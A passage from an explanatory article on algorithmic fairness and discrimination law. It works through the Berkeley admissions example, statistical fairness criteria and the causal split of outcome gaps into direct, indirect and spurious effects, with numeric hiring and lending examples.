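|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82% | 825 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 68% | 560 | 63% |
| C | 593 | 34% | 325 | 37% |
| D | 375 | 35% | 417 | 33% |
| E | 393 | 24% | 191 | 28% |
| F | 341 | 7% | 373 | 6% |
| Total | 1,835 | 30% | 2,691 | 45% |

Half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. According to a University of Pennsylvania calculation, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted if both groups had applied to each department in the same proportions and the admission rates had stayed the same. Peter Bickel and his co-authors, who published the original analysis in 1975, found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

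A simplified version shows what the overall rates don't show. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let W be 1 for applicants to science departments and 0 for applicants to the arts and humanities. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences. Models A and B below adapt Plečko and Bareinboim's two sets of equations, but change the constant in model B so that both models produce the same rates as well as the same gap. Model C combines a penalty for men with an advantage for science applicants.

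| Model | Probability of admission | All applicants (women, men) | Sciences (women, men) | Arts and humanities (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 + 0.70W | 45%, 59% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% |
| B | 0.45 + 0.14X | 45%, 59% | 45%, 59% | 45%, 59% |
| C | 0.20 − 0.14X + 0.70W | 55%, 55% | 90%, 76% | 20%, 6% |

Under model A, women's overall rate is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 45% and men's is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.7 = 59%. Model B gives the same two rates, but only model B involves direct discrimination. An auditor who checks demographic parity gets the same result for both. Splitting the applicants by department distinguishes the two models, because the gap disappears within departments under model A and remains under model B.

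Under model C, the university passes a test of demographic parity even though it directly penalises every man. A man's chance of admission is 14 points lower than that of a woman applying to the same department. The overall rates are equal only because men apply more often to the sciences, which raises their overall rate by 0.70 × 0.2 = 14 points. Here too, splitting the figures by department reveals the penalty. A rejected man could still bring a direct claim, since a court would compare him with a woman in similar circumstances, not with the average woman. Ferrara points out that a model can also favour a group through one feature, penalise it through another, and produce equal rates.

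### When splitting the data misleads

The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis because some unrecorded factor might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose a science department admits 90% of well-prepared men and 70% of other men, and half of its male applicants are well prepared, so it admits 80% of men overall. Women expect a cold reception, so only well-prepared women apply, and the department admits 80% of them. The overall admission rates for men and women are equal, but a well-prepared woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than a well-prepared man's.

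Comparing applicants with the same preparation would expose this, but Berkeley's data did not record preparation. Bhadane and colleagues say that later work using the Berkeley example has generally ignored Kruskal's point. They built a test that allows for such hidden factors by checking for patterns of application and admission that could not occur without a direct effect of sex, though there may still be a direct effect when the data pass the test.

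Opposing effects can still cancel out when candidates are split by test score. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires accountants on the basis of a test. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession early, so the female candidates are younger, and men and women end up with the same spread of scores. The company hires both at the same rate, overall and at each score, so demographic parity and conditional parity both hold. A causal decomposition of the zero gap finds an indirect effect of 14 points in women's favour and a spurious effect of 14 points against them. Whether this is unfair depends on why women leave. If they choose other careers, the balance may be acceptable, but if the profession drives them out, the equal hiring rate hides a disadvantage.

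### Different mechanisms, identical data

Hardt and colleagues showed that recording more variables can fail to solve such problems, even when an auditor has unlimited data on every variable that matters. Their two imaginary scenarios can be told as stories about two lenders. T is 1 if a borrower repays, and X is 1 for one group and −1 for the other.

The first lender's applicants repay at different rates depending on their group, and their financial records are related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score for this lender takes the number that summarises an applicant's record and adds 1 for the favoured group or subtracts 1 for the other. An applicant from the favoured group with a record of 0.5 therefore gets the same score, 1.5, as an applicant from the other group with a record of 2.5.

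Among the second lender's applicants, wealth differs by group, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The most accurate score equals wealth and does not use group. Two applicants who score 1.5 both have a wealth of 1.5.

The first lender openly profiles by group, while the second could at most face a claim of indirect discrimination. Yet Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that group, score and repayment occur together with the same frequencies for both lenders. In either scenario, an applicant from either group with a score of 1.5 has a 95% chance of repaying. Both lenders' scores therefore satisfy calibration and violate equalised odds, and any other criterion based only on these three variables must also give both lenders the same result.

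An auditor who also had every applicant's record and wealth still could not tell the two mechanisms apart, because either could have produced a dataset in which wealth always equals the record plus X. The two groups have identical scores among applicants with the same wealth, but their scores differ by two points among applicants with the same record. Whether conditional parity holds therefore depends on which feature the auditor holds fixed, and the frequencies give no reason to prefer one feature over the other.

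In practice an auditor would know which column contains wealth and which contains financial activity, and might be allowed to read the lender's code. That knowledge could settle the matter, but it is about the mechanism and doesn't come from the statistical test. Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using their criterion to find cases that need investigation. They don't treat a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.

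An auditor who knows enough about how the data arose can use the right statistical criterion in place of a causal one. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives three settings where this is possible. In a particular causal graph with measurement error, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. The equivalent criterion is equalised odds if people entered the dataset because of their outcomes, and calibration if they entered it because of their other features. In each setting the auditor can do the calculation with frequencies alone, but must first justify the causal graph.

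### Discrimination in the outcome

Another weakness of equalised odds and calibration is that they take T as the standard of correctness. An employer rarely observes how well someone would do a job, so it uses managers' ratings of the people it hired as T.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 workers in each group do the job well. Managers give good ratings to all 60 in group A but to only 40 of the 60 in group B. The employer then trains software that predicts the ratings perfectly, and shortlists everyone with a good predicted rating, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Measured against the ratings, equalised odds and calibration both hold perfectly, because everyone with a good rating is shortlisted and nobody else is. But a third of the good workers in group B lose their chance of an interview.

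Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage that equalised odds always permits a perfect prediction. They also warn that the measured outcome may be biased and advise choosing it carefully. Better measurement would correct the ratings in this example, but it would not help if managers had given group B worse training. Group B's performance would then really be lower, and an accurate T would record it. Under equalised odds, the difference would count as a legitimate reason for shortlisting fewer people from group B, although the employer had caused it. Demographic parity has faults, but it does not use T, so it would reveal the gap in both cases.

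### Training a model to have no gap

Developers also use statistical criteria as targets. They train a model to predict as accurately as possible on condition that the total variation is zero, and might hope that this removes discrimination of every kind. Plečko and Bareinboim proved a result against that hope, which they call the Fair Prediction Theorem. It concerns linear causal models whose coefficients are drawn at random between −1 and 1. For almost every such model, the most accurate linear predictor with a zero gap still has a direct, indirect or spurious effect that is not zero. (In mathematical terms, the exceptions have measure zero.)

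Model A of the Berkeley example shows why. Suppose that the university trains a linear model on model A's admissions, in which sex has no direct effect, and requires men and women to have the same average prediction. The predictor with the smallest average squared error is

$$0.17 - 0.14X + 0.70W$$

This is model C, apart from the constant. The requirement concerns only the two averages, so the way to meet it with the least loss of accuracy is to keep the ranking within each sex and lower every man's score by 14 points relative to the women's. Training for a zero gap has introduced direct discrimination into a process that had none.

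Plečko and Bareinboim also tried three published methods for closing the gap on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. All three substantially reduced the difference between white and non-white people but did not reliably bring the direct, indirect and spurious effects to zero.

The theorem is limited because real systems are often not linear, their coefficients are not drawn at random, and an effect that is not exactly zero may be too small to matter. A second part of the theorem covers effects that are close to zero. For any number of confounders and mediators, there is some margin around zero that contains all three effects in at most a quarter of cases. The theorem does not specify the width of this margin, so a developer cannot infer from it that the remaining effects will be large.

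The law also does not require all three effects to be zero. A university may be entitled to admit a larger share of applicants in some departments than in others, even if this leaves women with a lower overall admission rate. In that case, the developer should remove any direct effect and leave the effect of department alone, but a target based only on the total gap cannot specify this.

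## The causal view: splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

An employer that has to drop its bonus for group A but may keep its experience rule needs to know how much of the gap comes from each. Causal modellers divide the gap into a direct effect of the protected characteristic on the decision, an indirect effect that passes through mediators such as experience, and a spurious effect that comes from confounders such as region. Plečko and Bareinboim match these effects to the legal categories of disparate treatment, which corresponds to the direct effect, and disparate impact, which corresponds to the indirect and spurious effects together.

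### The argument for matching effects to doctrines

The match is closest for disparate treatment, where claimants compare themselves with similar people outside the protected class. If two applicants are alike in experience, region and everything else on record, any difference in how the software treats them must come through the arrow from X to Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already made this argument in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), citing *Carson v Bethlehem Steel* (1996). In that case, a federal appeal court wrote that the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

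Pearl added that these cases are not about the effect of sex on qualifications or the effect of qualifications on hiring. That is true of disparate treatment but not of disparate impact, as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* shows. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore extend the match to disparate impact. A neutral rule does not use X, so any gap it produces must come through something it does use, such as experience or region. The employer then has to justify using that factor, which is why Plečko and Bareinboim consider business necessity a causal question.

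In a 2023 revision of their work, Plečko and Bareinboim place the two doctrines at opposite ends of a spectrum. At the disparate treatment end, the characteristic has no direct effect on the decision, which they regard as the minimum requirement, and at the disparate impact end it has no effect at all. Business necessity determines which indirect and spurious effects an employer may keep. An employer that could justify its experience rule but not its region rule could keep the indirect effect but would have to remove the direct and spurious ones.

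Not all modellers include the spurious effect in this scheme. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) pairs disparate treatment with the direct effect and disparate impact with the indirect effect, and its graphs contain no confounders. Under that approach, the region rule would fall outside both doctrines unless region were a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim's wider version fits the law better, since *Essop* established that a claimant need not explain why a rule disadvantages her group.

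Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, give an example of a gap that is entirely spurious. In an imaginary society where education makes people less religious, a company hires only highly educated people. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the company hired every non-believer and no believers. The usual measures of total, direct and indirect effects were all close to zero, because the applicants' beliefs had no effect on hiring. Statisticians call such an association "spurious", but the believers still missed out on the jobs, and they could win an indirect discrimination claim if the company failed to justify its education requirement.

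### The standard fairness model and its paths

Zhang and Bareinboim named the standard fairness model, and Plečko and Bareinboim later defined it formally, with the same arrows as the hiring graph. Z and W can each contain many variables or none. The Berkeley graph has no confounders, and its only mediator is the department. COMPAS rated non-white people as high risk nine percentage points more often than white people. For this case, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and sex in Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in W.

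Zhang and Bareinboim proved that the arrows among the confounders, or among the mediators, do not affect the group averages in this section. But the model assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both experience and shortlisting, the kind of assumption Kruskal questioned at Berkeley. Zhang and Bareinboim also point out that the model can fit any pattern of data on X, Z, W and Y. An analyst therefore cannot confirm it by checking its fit, and has to defend it with knowledge of how the decisions were made.

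Plečko and Bareinboim define three structural criteria, each of which is a yes-or-no question about the true equations:

- **Direct:** is X an input to the equation for Y?
- **Indirect:** does X affect any of the other inputs to that equation?
- **Spurious:** does anything influence both X and Y, other than by influencing Y through X?

Plečko and Bareinboim tightened the spurious criterion in 2023 by first deleting the arrows that leave X and then looking for common causes. Without this step, anything that influenced a person's ethnic group would count as a common cause whenever ethnic group affected the decision.

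Someone with the software's code could answer the direct question by reading it, and the answer would be yes for any bonus, however small. An auditor with only data needs a number that indicates whether the path exists. Plečko and Bareinboim call the number admissible if it is always zero when the path is absent, so any other value proves the path exists. Total variation is not an admissible measure of direct discrimination, because model A in the Berkeley example produces a 14-point gap with no arrow from sex to admission. The direct, indirect and spurious effects are admissible, but an effect of zero does not prove that the path is absent.

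### Pearl's natural effects

To isolate a direct effect, an analyst has to hold the mediator fixed and decide at what value. One option is to give everyone the same value, say five years of experience, which gives what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. The other is to assign each person the experience they would have had as a member of group B, which gives the natural direct effect.

The choice between the controlled and natural direct effect matters if the size of the direct effect depends on the mediator. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing if the patient's aspirin intake stays at its untreated level of zero, but it works if the experimenter fixes the intake at some higher level. Similarly, software might give the bonus for group A only to applicants with at least five years'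 experience. Measuring the controlled effect at five years would make it seem that every member of group B loses out, while the natural effect includes a loss only for those who have the experience.

Let x<sub>1</sub> stand for group A and x<sub>0</sub> for group B. The natural direct effect of moving from group B to group A is

$$NDE_{x_0,x_1} = P(Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}=1) - P(Y_{x_0}=1)$$

The last term is the shortlisting rate if everyone belonged to group B. The term before it is the rate if the software treated everyone as a member of group A, but everyone had the experience they would have had in group B. The earlier term is a nested counterfactual. As *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) explains, the value given to W is itself the answer to a what-if question inside another one. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such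 terms "cross-world" because they combine experience from one imagined world with treatment from another.

A nested counterfactual can be broken into simpler pieces. For each possible amount of experience w, the analyst needs the probability that a person would have w as a member of group B and would also be shortlisted as a member of group A with w. The nested counterfactual is the sum of these probabilities:

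$$P(Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}=1) = \sum_w P(Y_{x_1,w}=1,\; W_{x_0}=w)$$

An indirect effect is harder to isolate, because no variable lies on the arrow from X to Y, so there is nothing to hold constant that would block it. Pearl's solution was to keep X at x<sub>0</sub> in the equation for the decision and change only the mediator:

$$NIE_{x_0,x_1} = P(Y_{x_0,W_{x_1}}=1) - P(Y_{x_0}=1)$$

Pearl explained both effects in terms of policies. In the hiring example, the direct effect is the change in shortlisting if the employer treated applications from group B as though they came from group A. The indirect effect is the change if members of group B acquired the experience of group A. Pearl also suggested that lawmakers could use the indirect effect to predict how much preference for one sex would remain after a ban on asking applicants their sex. The prediction holds only if nothing else in the application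 acts as a proxy for sex.

### Effects within one group

Natural effects average over the whole population, and they leave out confounding altogether, so neither effect includes the difference in region between the groups. Zhang and Bareinboim dealt with this by measuring the effects among people who actually belong to one group, and by adding a spurious effect. For group B, the definitions are:

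$$DE_{x_0,x_1}(x_0) = P(Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}=1 \mid x_0) - P(Y_{x_0}=1 \mid x_0)$$

$$IE_{x_1,x_0}(x_0) = P(Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}=1 \mid x_0) - P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid x_0)$$

$$SE_{x_1,x_0} = P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid x_0) - P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid x_1)$$

The subscripts give the direction of the change, and the x<sub>0</sub> in brackets means that the people concerned are in group B.

The direct effect is less hypothetical here than in Pearl's version, because the experience that a member of group B would have in group B is the experience she actually has. The effect is the difference between her actual chance and the chance she would have if the software took her for a member of group A and the rest of her application stayed the same. This comparison is close to the one British law makes with a hypothetical comparator. An auditor with access to the software could measure the effect by changing the ethnic group on every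 application from group B.

That experiment cannot measure the indirect effect, because it leaves experience unchanged. The spurious effect compares two sets of people rather than two versions of the same people. It is the difference that would remain if everyone belonged to group A and had the experience that goes with it. A difference would remain because the people now in group B would still live in different places from the people now in group A.

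Together, the three effects account for the total variation (TV), which is group A's actual rate minus group B's.

The actual rate for group B, P(Y=1 | x<sub>0</sub>), is the same as P(Y<sub>x₀</sub>=1 | x<sub>0</sub>), because setting X to the value it already has changes nothing. The same goes for group A. Adding and subtracting the two intermediate rates for group B gives

$$\begin{aligned} TV = {} & [P(Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}=1 \mid x_0) - P(Y_{x_0}=1 \mid x_0)] \\ & - [P(Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}=1 \mid x_0) - P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid x_0)] \\ & - [P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid x_0) - P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid x_1)] \end{aligned}$$

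The brackets contain the three effects, so

$$TV = DE_{x_0,x_1}(x_0) - IE_{x_1,x_0}(x_0) - SE_{x_1,x_0}$$

Zhang and Bareinboim call this the causal explanation formula. It holds for any structural causal model, whatever the form of its equations, but an analyst may not be able to compute its terms from data.

### The hiring example in numbers

Suppose that the software shortlists applicants with probability

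$$P(Y=1) = 0.10 + 0.05X + 0.40W + 0.20Z$$

W is now 1 for applicants with at least five years' experience and 0 for the rest. It equals 1 with probability 0.30 + 0.25X, so 55% of group A and 30% of group B have that much experience. Z is 1 for applicants from the capital, who make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Group A's shortlisting rate is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 49%. Group B's is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 30%.

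The gap is 19 percentage points, and the formula divides it by moving from group B's rate to group A's in three steps:

| Applicants | Bonus | Share with experience | Share in the capital | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B as it is | no | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Group B, treated as group A | yes | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Group B, with group A's experience as well | yes | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| Group A as it is | yes | 55% | 60% | 49% |

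The steps are 5 points for the bonus, 10 for experience and 4 for region. The formula subtracts the last two because it measures them downwards. The indirect effect goes from 45% to 35%, so it is −10 points, and the spurious effect goes from 49% to 45%, so it is −4. Subtracting them gives 5 − (−10) − (−4) = 19 points.

From these figures, a court would see that the employer could try to justify the 10 points of the gap from experience and the 4 from region, but not the 5 from the bonus. Modellers disagree about when to treat a path like the one through experience as permissible.

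Modellers also use the breakdown to compare remedies. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap was 35.2 points. Removing the direct effect would have left a gap of 27.7 points, removing the indirect effect 30.6, and removing the spurious effect 12.1. An organisation that concentrated on direct discrimination would have missed most of the disparity.

The parts can be expressed as simple percentages of the gap, but these stop making sense when the effects oppose one another. In the hiring example, about 26% of the gap is direct, 53% indirect and 21% spurious. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) have proposed measures of the proportion of discrimination that is direct or indirect. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap was less than one point because a direct and an indirect effect of about 80 points each nearly cancelled out. The same happens on a smaller scale in model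 C of the Berkeley example.

The three parts do not always correspond to the employer's rules. In a linear model such as this one, where p, q and r are the effects of X, W and Z on the shortlisting rate, a is the effect of X on experience, b is the effect of region on experience and d is the difference in region between the groups, the parts are

$$DE = p, \qquad IE = aq, \qquad SE = d(r + bq)$$

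In the hiring example, region has no effect on experience, so b is zero. If living in the capital instead raised an applicant's chance of having five years' experience by 10 percentage points, the experience rule would produce a gap of 10.8 points, because group A lives in the capital more often and would gain a further advantage in experience. Under the formula, 10 of these points are indirect and 0.8 are spurious. A court would ask about the whole 10.8, because disparate impact and indirect discrimination both concern what a particular practice does to a group, whereas the causal parts concern how the characteristic is connected to the decision. A lawyer who wanted to know the effect of one rule would have to add up its indirect and spurious parts.

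### When the same experience counts for more

In the hiring example, the minus signs only reflect the direction in which the effects are measured. Zhang and Bareinboim show that in any linear model the gap is the sum of the three effects if all three are measured from x<sub>0</sub> to x<sub>1</sub>. Pearl had already found that the total causal effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects in a linear model, but not in general.

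The plain sum fails if the characteristic changes how much a mediator counts. Suppose that the software keeps the same rules but also gives members of group A an extra 20 percentage points if they have the experience:

$$P(Y=1) = 0.10 + 0.05X + 0.40W + 0.20Z + 0.20XW$$

Group A's rate rises to 60%, while group B's stays at 30%. If the software treated group B as if it were group A, it would shortlist 41% of group B, so the direct effect is 11 points. If group B also had group A's experience, its rate would rise another 15 points to 56%. Region accounts for the remaining 4 points of the gap.

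Suppose instead that the analyst starts from group B and measures the indirect effect while the software treats everyone as a member of that group. Nobody gets the extra credit, so the additional experience is worth only 10 points. The sum is then 11 + 10 + 4 = 25, 5 points short. The missing 5 points arise only when people have both group A's experience and group A's treatment. The formula includes them by measuring the effect of the change in experience after the change in treatment.

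The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined effects of this kind in 1992. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), they used the terms "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", and Pearl renamed the direct effect "natural" to emphasise that the mediator keeps its natural variation. The older names make it clearer that the 5 points that depend on both changes are included in the total indirect effect of 15 points and not in the pure direct effect of 11. *A First Course in Causal Inference* defines the indirect effect with the treatment already switched on. This makes it 15 rather than −15, so the direct and indirect effects can be added.

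The analyst could also start from group A and work down. Zhang and Bareinboim give a second version of the formula that does this:

$$TV = SE_{x_0,x_1} + IE_{x_0,x_1}(x_1) - DE_{x_1,x_0}(x_1)$$

If the software treated applicants from group A as if they were from group B, group A's rate would fall from 60% to 44%. By this formula, the direct part of the gap is 16 points, the indirect part 10 and the spurious part 4. Direct discrimination was 11 points by the other formula, with the same software and the same applicants.

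Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. Group B loses 11 points by not being treated as group A, which is the relevant figure for a claimant who wants to know how much her group lost through discrimination. Group A gains 16 points by not being treated as group B, so the gap would shrink by 16 points if the employer withdrew this special treatment. An expert who testifies that "11 points of the gap are due to direct discrimination" should say which comparison this refers to, because an employer would prefer the smaller number and could quote it without miscalculating.

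### What an average of zero can hide

A direct effect can be zero on average even though the software uses the characteristic in every decision. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a start-up decides whom to hire using sex, age and whether applicants have a doctorate. With X equal to 1 for men, Z equal to 1 for older applicants and W equal to 1 for those with a doctorate, the chance of being hired is

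$$P(Y=1) = \tfrac{1}{5}(X + Z - 2XZ) + \tfrac{1}{6}W$$

Among younger applicants, men have a 20-point advantage over women with the same qualifications, while among older applicants women have the same advantage over men. Half of all applicants are older, so the two advantages cancel out and the natural direct effect is zero. The example still meets the structural criterion for direct discrimination, because sex appears in the equation.

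Measuring the direct effect only among women reveals some of the discrimination. More of the women in this example are young than old, and on average they would be 3.6 points more likely to get the job if the company treated them as men. This is one reason Plečko and Bareinboim prefer group-conditional effects to natural ones. They call one measure more powerful than another if it detects everything the other does and sometimes more. In this example, though, the group-conditional direct effect would also be zero if exactly half of the women were old.

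Splitting the applicants by age reveals both 20-point effects. An analyst can keep conditioning on more facts until the effect concerns a single person. But more specific measures require stronger assumptions, and even a complete causal graph is generally not enough to compute the effect for one person.

As with model C, the zero average is no defence to a claim of direct discrimination. A younger woman whom the start-up rejects can compare herself with a younger man, and an older man can compare himself with an older woman. An audit that reports only the average direct effect could therefore clear software that discriminates against most of the people who apply through it.

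A company might also choose a subgroup for which the effect is zero. In Plečko and Bareinboim's second start-up example, men have a 10-point advantage over women with the same education, but only among people with fewer than 20 years of education. The average direct effect is 9.2 points. The company replies that it is mainly interested in highly educated people, and Plečko and Bareinboim agree that it does not discriminate against women in that group. This would be relevant to a claim by a woman with 21 years of education, but a woman with 14 years could still point to a man with the same education who had a better chance than she did.

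Even an average that correctly shows discrimination does not establish whether it changed the outcome for a particular applicant. In the original hiring example, the software rejects 70 of every 100 applicants from group B, and would have shortlisted five more if it had given them the bonus. Assuming that the bonus never causes anyone to be rejected, 5 of the 70 rejected applicants, or about 7%, were rejected because they didn't receive it. With both the bonus and the experience they would have gained as members of group A, 15 of the 70, or about 21%, would have been shortlisted. Pearl calls this second proportion the probability of sufficiency. Neither figure shows which applicants these are, so a rejected applicant would need evidence about her own score to show that she was one of them.

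## Which indirect paths a causal model should permit

In the hiring example, the software shortlists 49% of group A and 30% of group B. The bonus accounts for 5 points of this 19-point gap, experience for 10 and region for 4. An employer may keep the part of the gap that comes from neutral rules it can justify, so a causal model of the law needs a list of permitted paths. If the list is empty, all 19 points are objectionable. Permitting the path through experience leaves 9 objectionable points, and also permitting the path through region leaves only the 5 from the bonus. Modellers have proposed several ways to draw up the list, and these can give different results for the same software.

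### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness permits no effect of the characteristic at all. Kusner and colleagues require that, for every combination of ethnic group x, region z and experience w,

$$P(Y_{x_1}=1 \mid X=x, Z=z, W=w) = P(Y_{x_0}=1 \mid X=x, Z=z, W=w)$$

Both sides concern the same applicant, whose experience changes with her group. Software that uses only features that the characteristic does not affect always satisfies counterfactual fairness. Region is such a feature in the hiring graph, so counterfactual fairness forbids 15 of the 19 points and permits the other 4.

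The argument for forbidding the experience path is that group B has less experience because employers refused to hire its members, and that rewarding experience passes this disadvantage on. Kusner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to true outcomes. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their income and default on loans, a bank that predicts defaults perfectly is still unfair under their definition.

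The employer can still use part of the information in an applicant's experience. Kusner and colleagues took this approach with data on 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex affected entrance test scores and earlier grades, so they could not use those scores and grades directly. Instead, they estimated how much race and sex shifted each one and predicted first-year grades from what remained. The prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables.

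In the earlier model of the hiring example, where group B averages four years of experience and group A seven, this method would treat five years in group B like eight years in group A, since each is one year above its group's average. An employer might reply that the job needs eight years of practice and that someone with five has less, whatever the reason. If a court agreed that the job needed the practice, the employer could count actual years. So counterfactual fairness is stricter than the law about experience, though it is more lenient about region.

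Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness treats the protected characteristic's entire effect as a problem. They do not consider it unfair that women at Berkeley had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues accept this objection in a supplement and offer a version in which the analyst lists the unfair paths. Kusner and colleagues would permit the path through department if the choice is under the applicant's control. It is harder to maintain that applicants control this choice if women avoid a department because they expect to be unwelcome there.

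### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the analyst label individual variables as resolving if the characteristic affects them in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from X to Y without passing through a resolving variable. If experience is resolving, only the bonus remains, which is 5 points. Region does not count, because no arrow leads to it from X. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no statistical criterion can detect unresolved discrimination in general, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables.

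They call this the skeptical viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Under their benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that the analyst has marked as a proxy, such as a name. The experience rule is then allowed without justification. Even the bonus is allowed unless the analyst marks the ethnic group entry on the application form as a proxy.

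The skeptical viewpoint is closer to current law, because an employer must justify its rule once the claimant has proved the disadvantage. The Office of Legal Counsel's proposal to presume that aptitude tests and diploma requirements are job-related would move American law towards the benevolent viewpoint.

Removing a proxy from the inputs may not remove its influence. Suppose that earlier employers turned away people with names typical of group B, so each of them has one year less experience, and that the software awards a point per year of experience. Even without names as an input, the software still gives these applicants one point less. Kilbertus and colleagues require that the chance of each decision stay the same whatever name an analyst assigns to the applicants. To meet this requirement, they would include the name as an input and have the software add the point back.

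### Path-specific effects

A variable can lie on several paths, and an analyst may object to only some of them. A path-specific effect measures the change in the decision when the characteristic changes along a chosen set of paths, π, and keeps its old value along all the others, written π̄:

$$PSE_{\pi} = P(Y_{x_1|\pi,\;x_0|\bar{\pi}}=1) - P(Y_{x_0}=1)$$

The causal effect along a set of paths π is the natural direct effect if π contains only the arrow from X to Y, and the natural indirect effect if π contains every other causal path. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, show why the indirect effect alone is too coarse. In their hiring graph, sex affects both education and hobbies, and the employer uses both. The survey treats education as a legitimate reason to prefer someone and a mechanical hobby as a proxy for being male,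 but the indirect effect combines the paths through both.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, sort the paths by whether they are legally justified. They call unjustified features "redlining attributes", after the practice of using a person's neighbourhood to decide on a loan. Direct discrimination is the effect along the arrow from X to Y, and indirect discrimination is the effect along all causal paths that pass through at least one redlining attribute. In their lending example, the path from race through income to the loan is explainable, and the path through zip code is discriminatory.

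A path can be acceptable for one job but not for another. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. They adjust a model so that the effect along the forbidden paths falls within bounds that the analyst sets.

Chiappa and Gillam apply the idea to individuals. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the characteristic been different along the unfair paths only. They object that Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over every feature that an unfair path affects. If the experience path were unfair, an applicant from group B with a year more experience than her group's average would get no credit for that year. Chiappa and Gillam would correct her record for the effect of her group but keep the extra year.

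These proposals can differ on a path that runs through two features. Suppose landlords keep group B out of the capital, and living there raises an applicant's chance of having five years' experience by 10 percentage points. A path then runs from ethnic group to region to experience to the decision. It contributes 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points. If the employer can justify using experience but not region, Kilbertus and colleagues permit this path because it passes through experience, while Zhang and colleagues forbid it because it passes through region.

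A court would ask whether the employer may use experience, and if so, it would not matter why group B has less of it. Kilbertus and colleagues reach the same result. But suppose that experienced people move to the capital. The path now runs through experience and then region, and Kilbertus and colleagues still permit it, although the employer has not justified its use of region. To match the law in both cases, a definition would have to depend only on the last feature before the decision.

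### Business-necessity sets

The proposals so far limit effects along forbidden paths but not along permitted ones. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) limits both. The analyst decides which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects belong in a business-necessity set. Effects outside the set must be zero, and each effect inside it must equal the corresponding effect on the true outcome, T.

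Suppose the set contains only the indirect effect, and applicants with five years' experience are 24 percentage points more likely to do the job well than otherwise similar applicants. The share of people with that experience differs by 25 points between the groups, so experience accounts for 0.25 × 24 = 6 points of the difference in how likely they are to do the job well. But the software raises an experienced applicant's chance by 40 points, which produces a gap of 10 points. Under this test, the employer may keep only 6 of those 10 points, and the other 4 raise the objectionable part of the gap from 9 points to 13.

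Plečko and Bareinboim use these sets to connect two statistical criteria, statistical parity (also called demographic parity) and predictive parity (which, for a score, is the same as calibration). Except in degenerate cases, a predictor can satisfy both only if the characteristic and the true outcome are unrelated.

If the business-necessity set is empty, all three effects must be zero, so the gap they add up to is also zero, which is statistical parity. If the set contains all three effects, the software may reproduce every difference between the groups in the true outcome. The most accurate score does this, and it also satisfies predictive parity. The other sets fall between these two cases. An organisation can therefore decide which differences it has a good reason to reproduce, rather than having to choose between two incompatible formulas.

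Employers mostly can't use the predictive-parity end of this range, because the set would have to include the direct effect, and the software would then have to use ethnic group itself wherever that improved its predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim left the direct effect out of every set they tried on the COMPAS data about reoffending. Of those sets, the empty one brought the two racial groups' predictions closest together. The set with both the indirect and spurious effects came closest to predictive parity and gave the best predictions of reoffending.

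They also imagined a court that permits differences due to age and sex but not those due to criminal record. COMPAS would fail that court's test, partly because of an indirect effect of 7.7 points. If the court also permitted differences due to criminal record, the question would be why the effect was 7.7 points when the same path accounted for only 5.1 points in actual reoffending.

### Gaps that the characteristic did not cause

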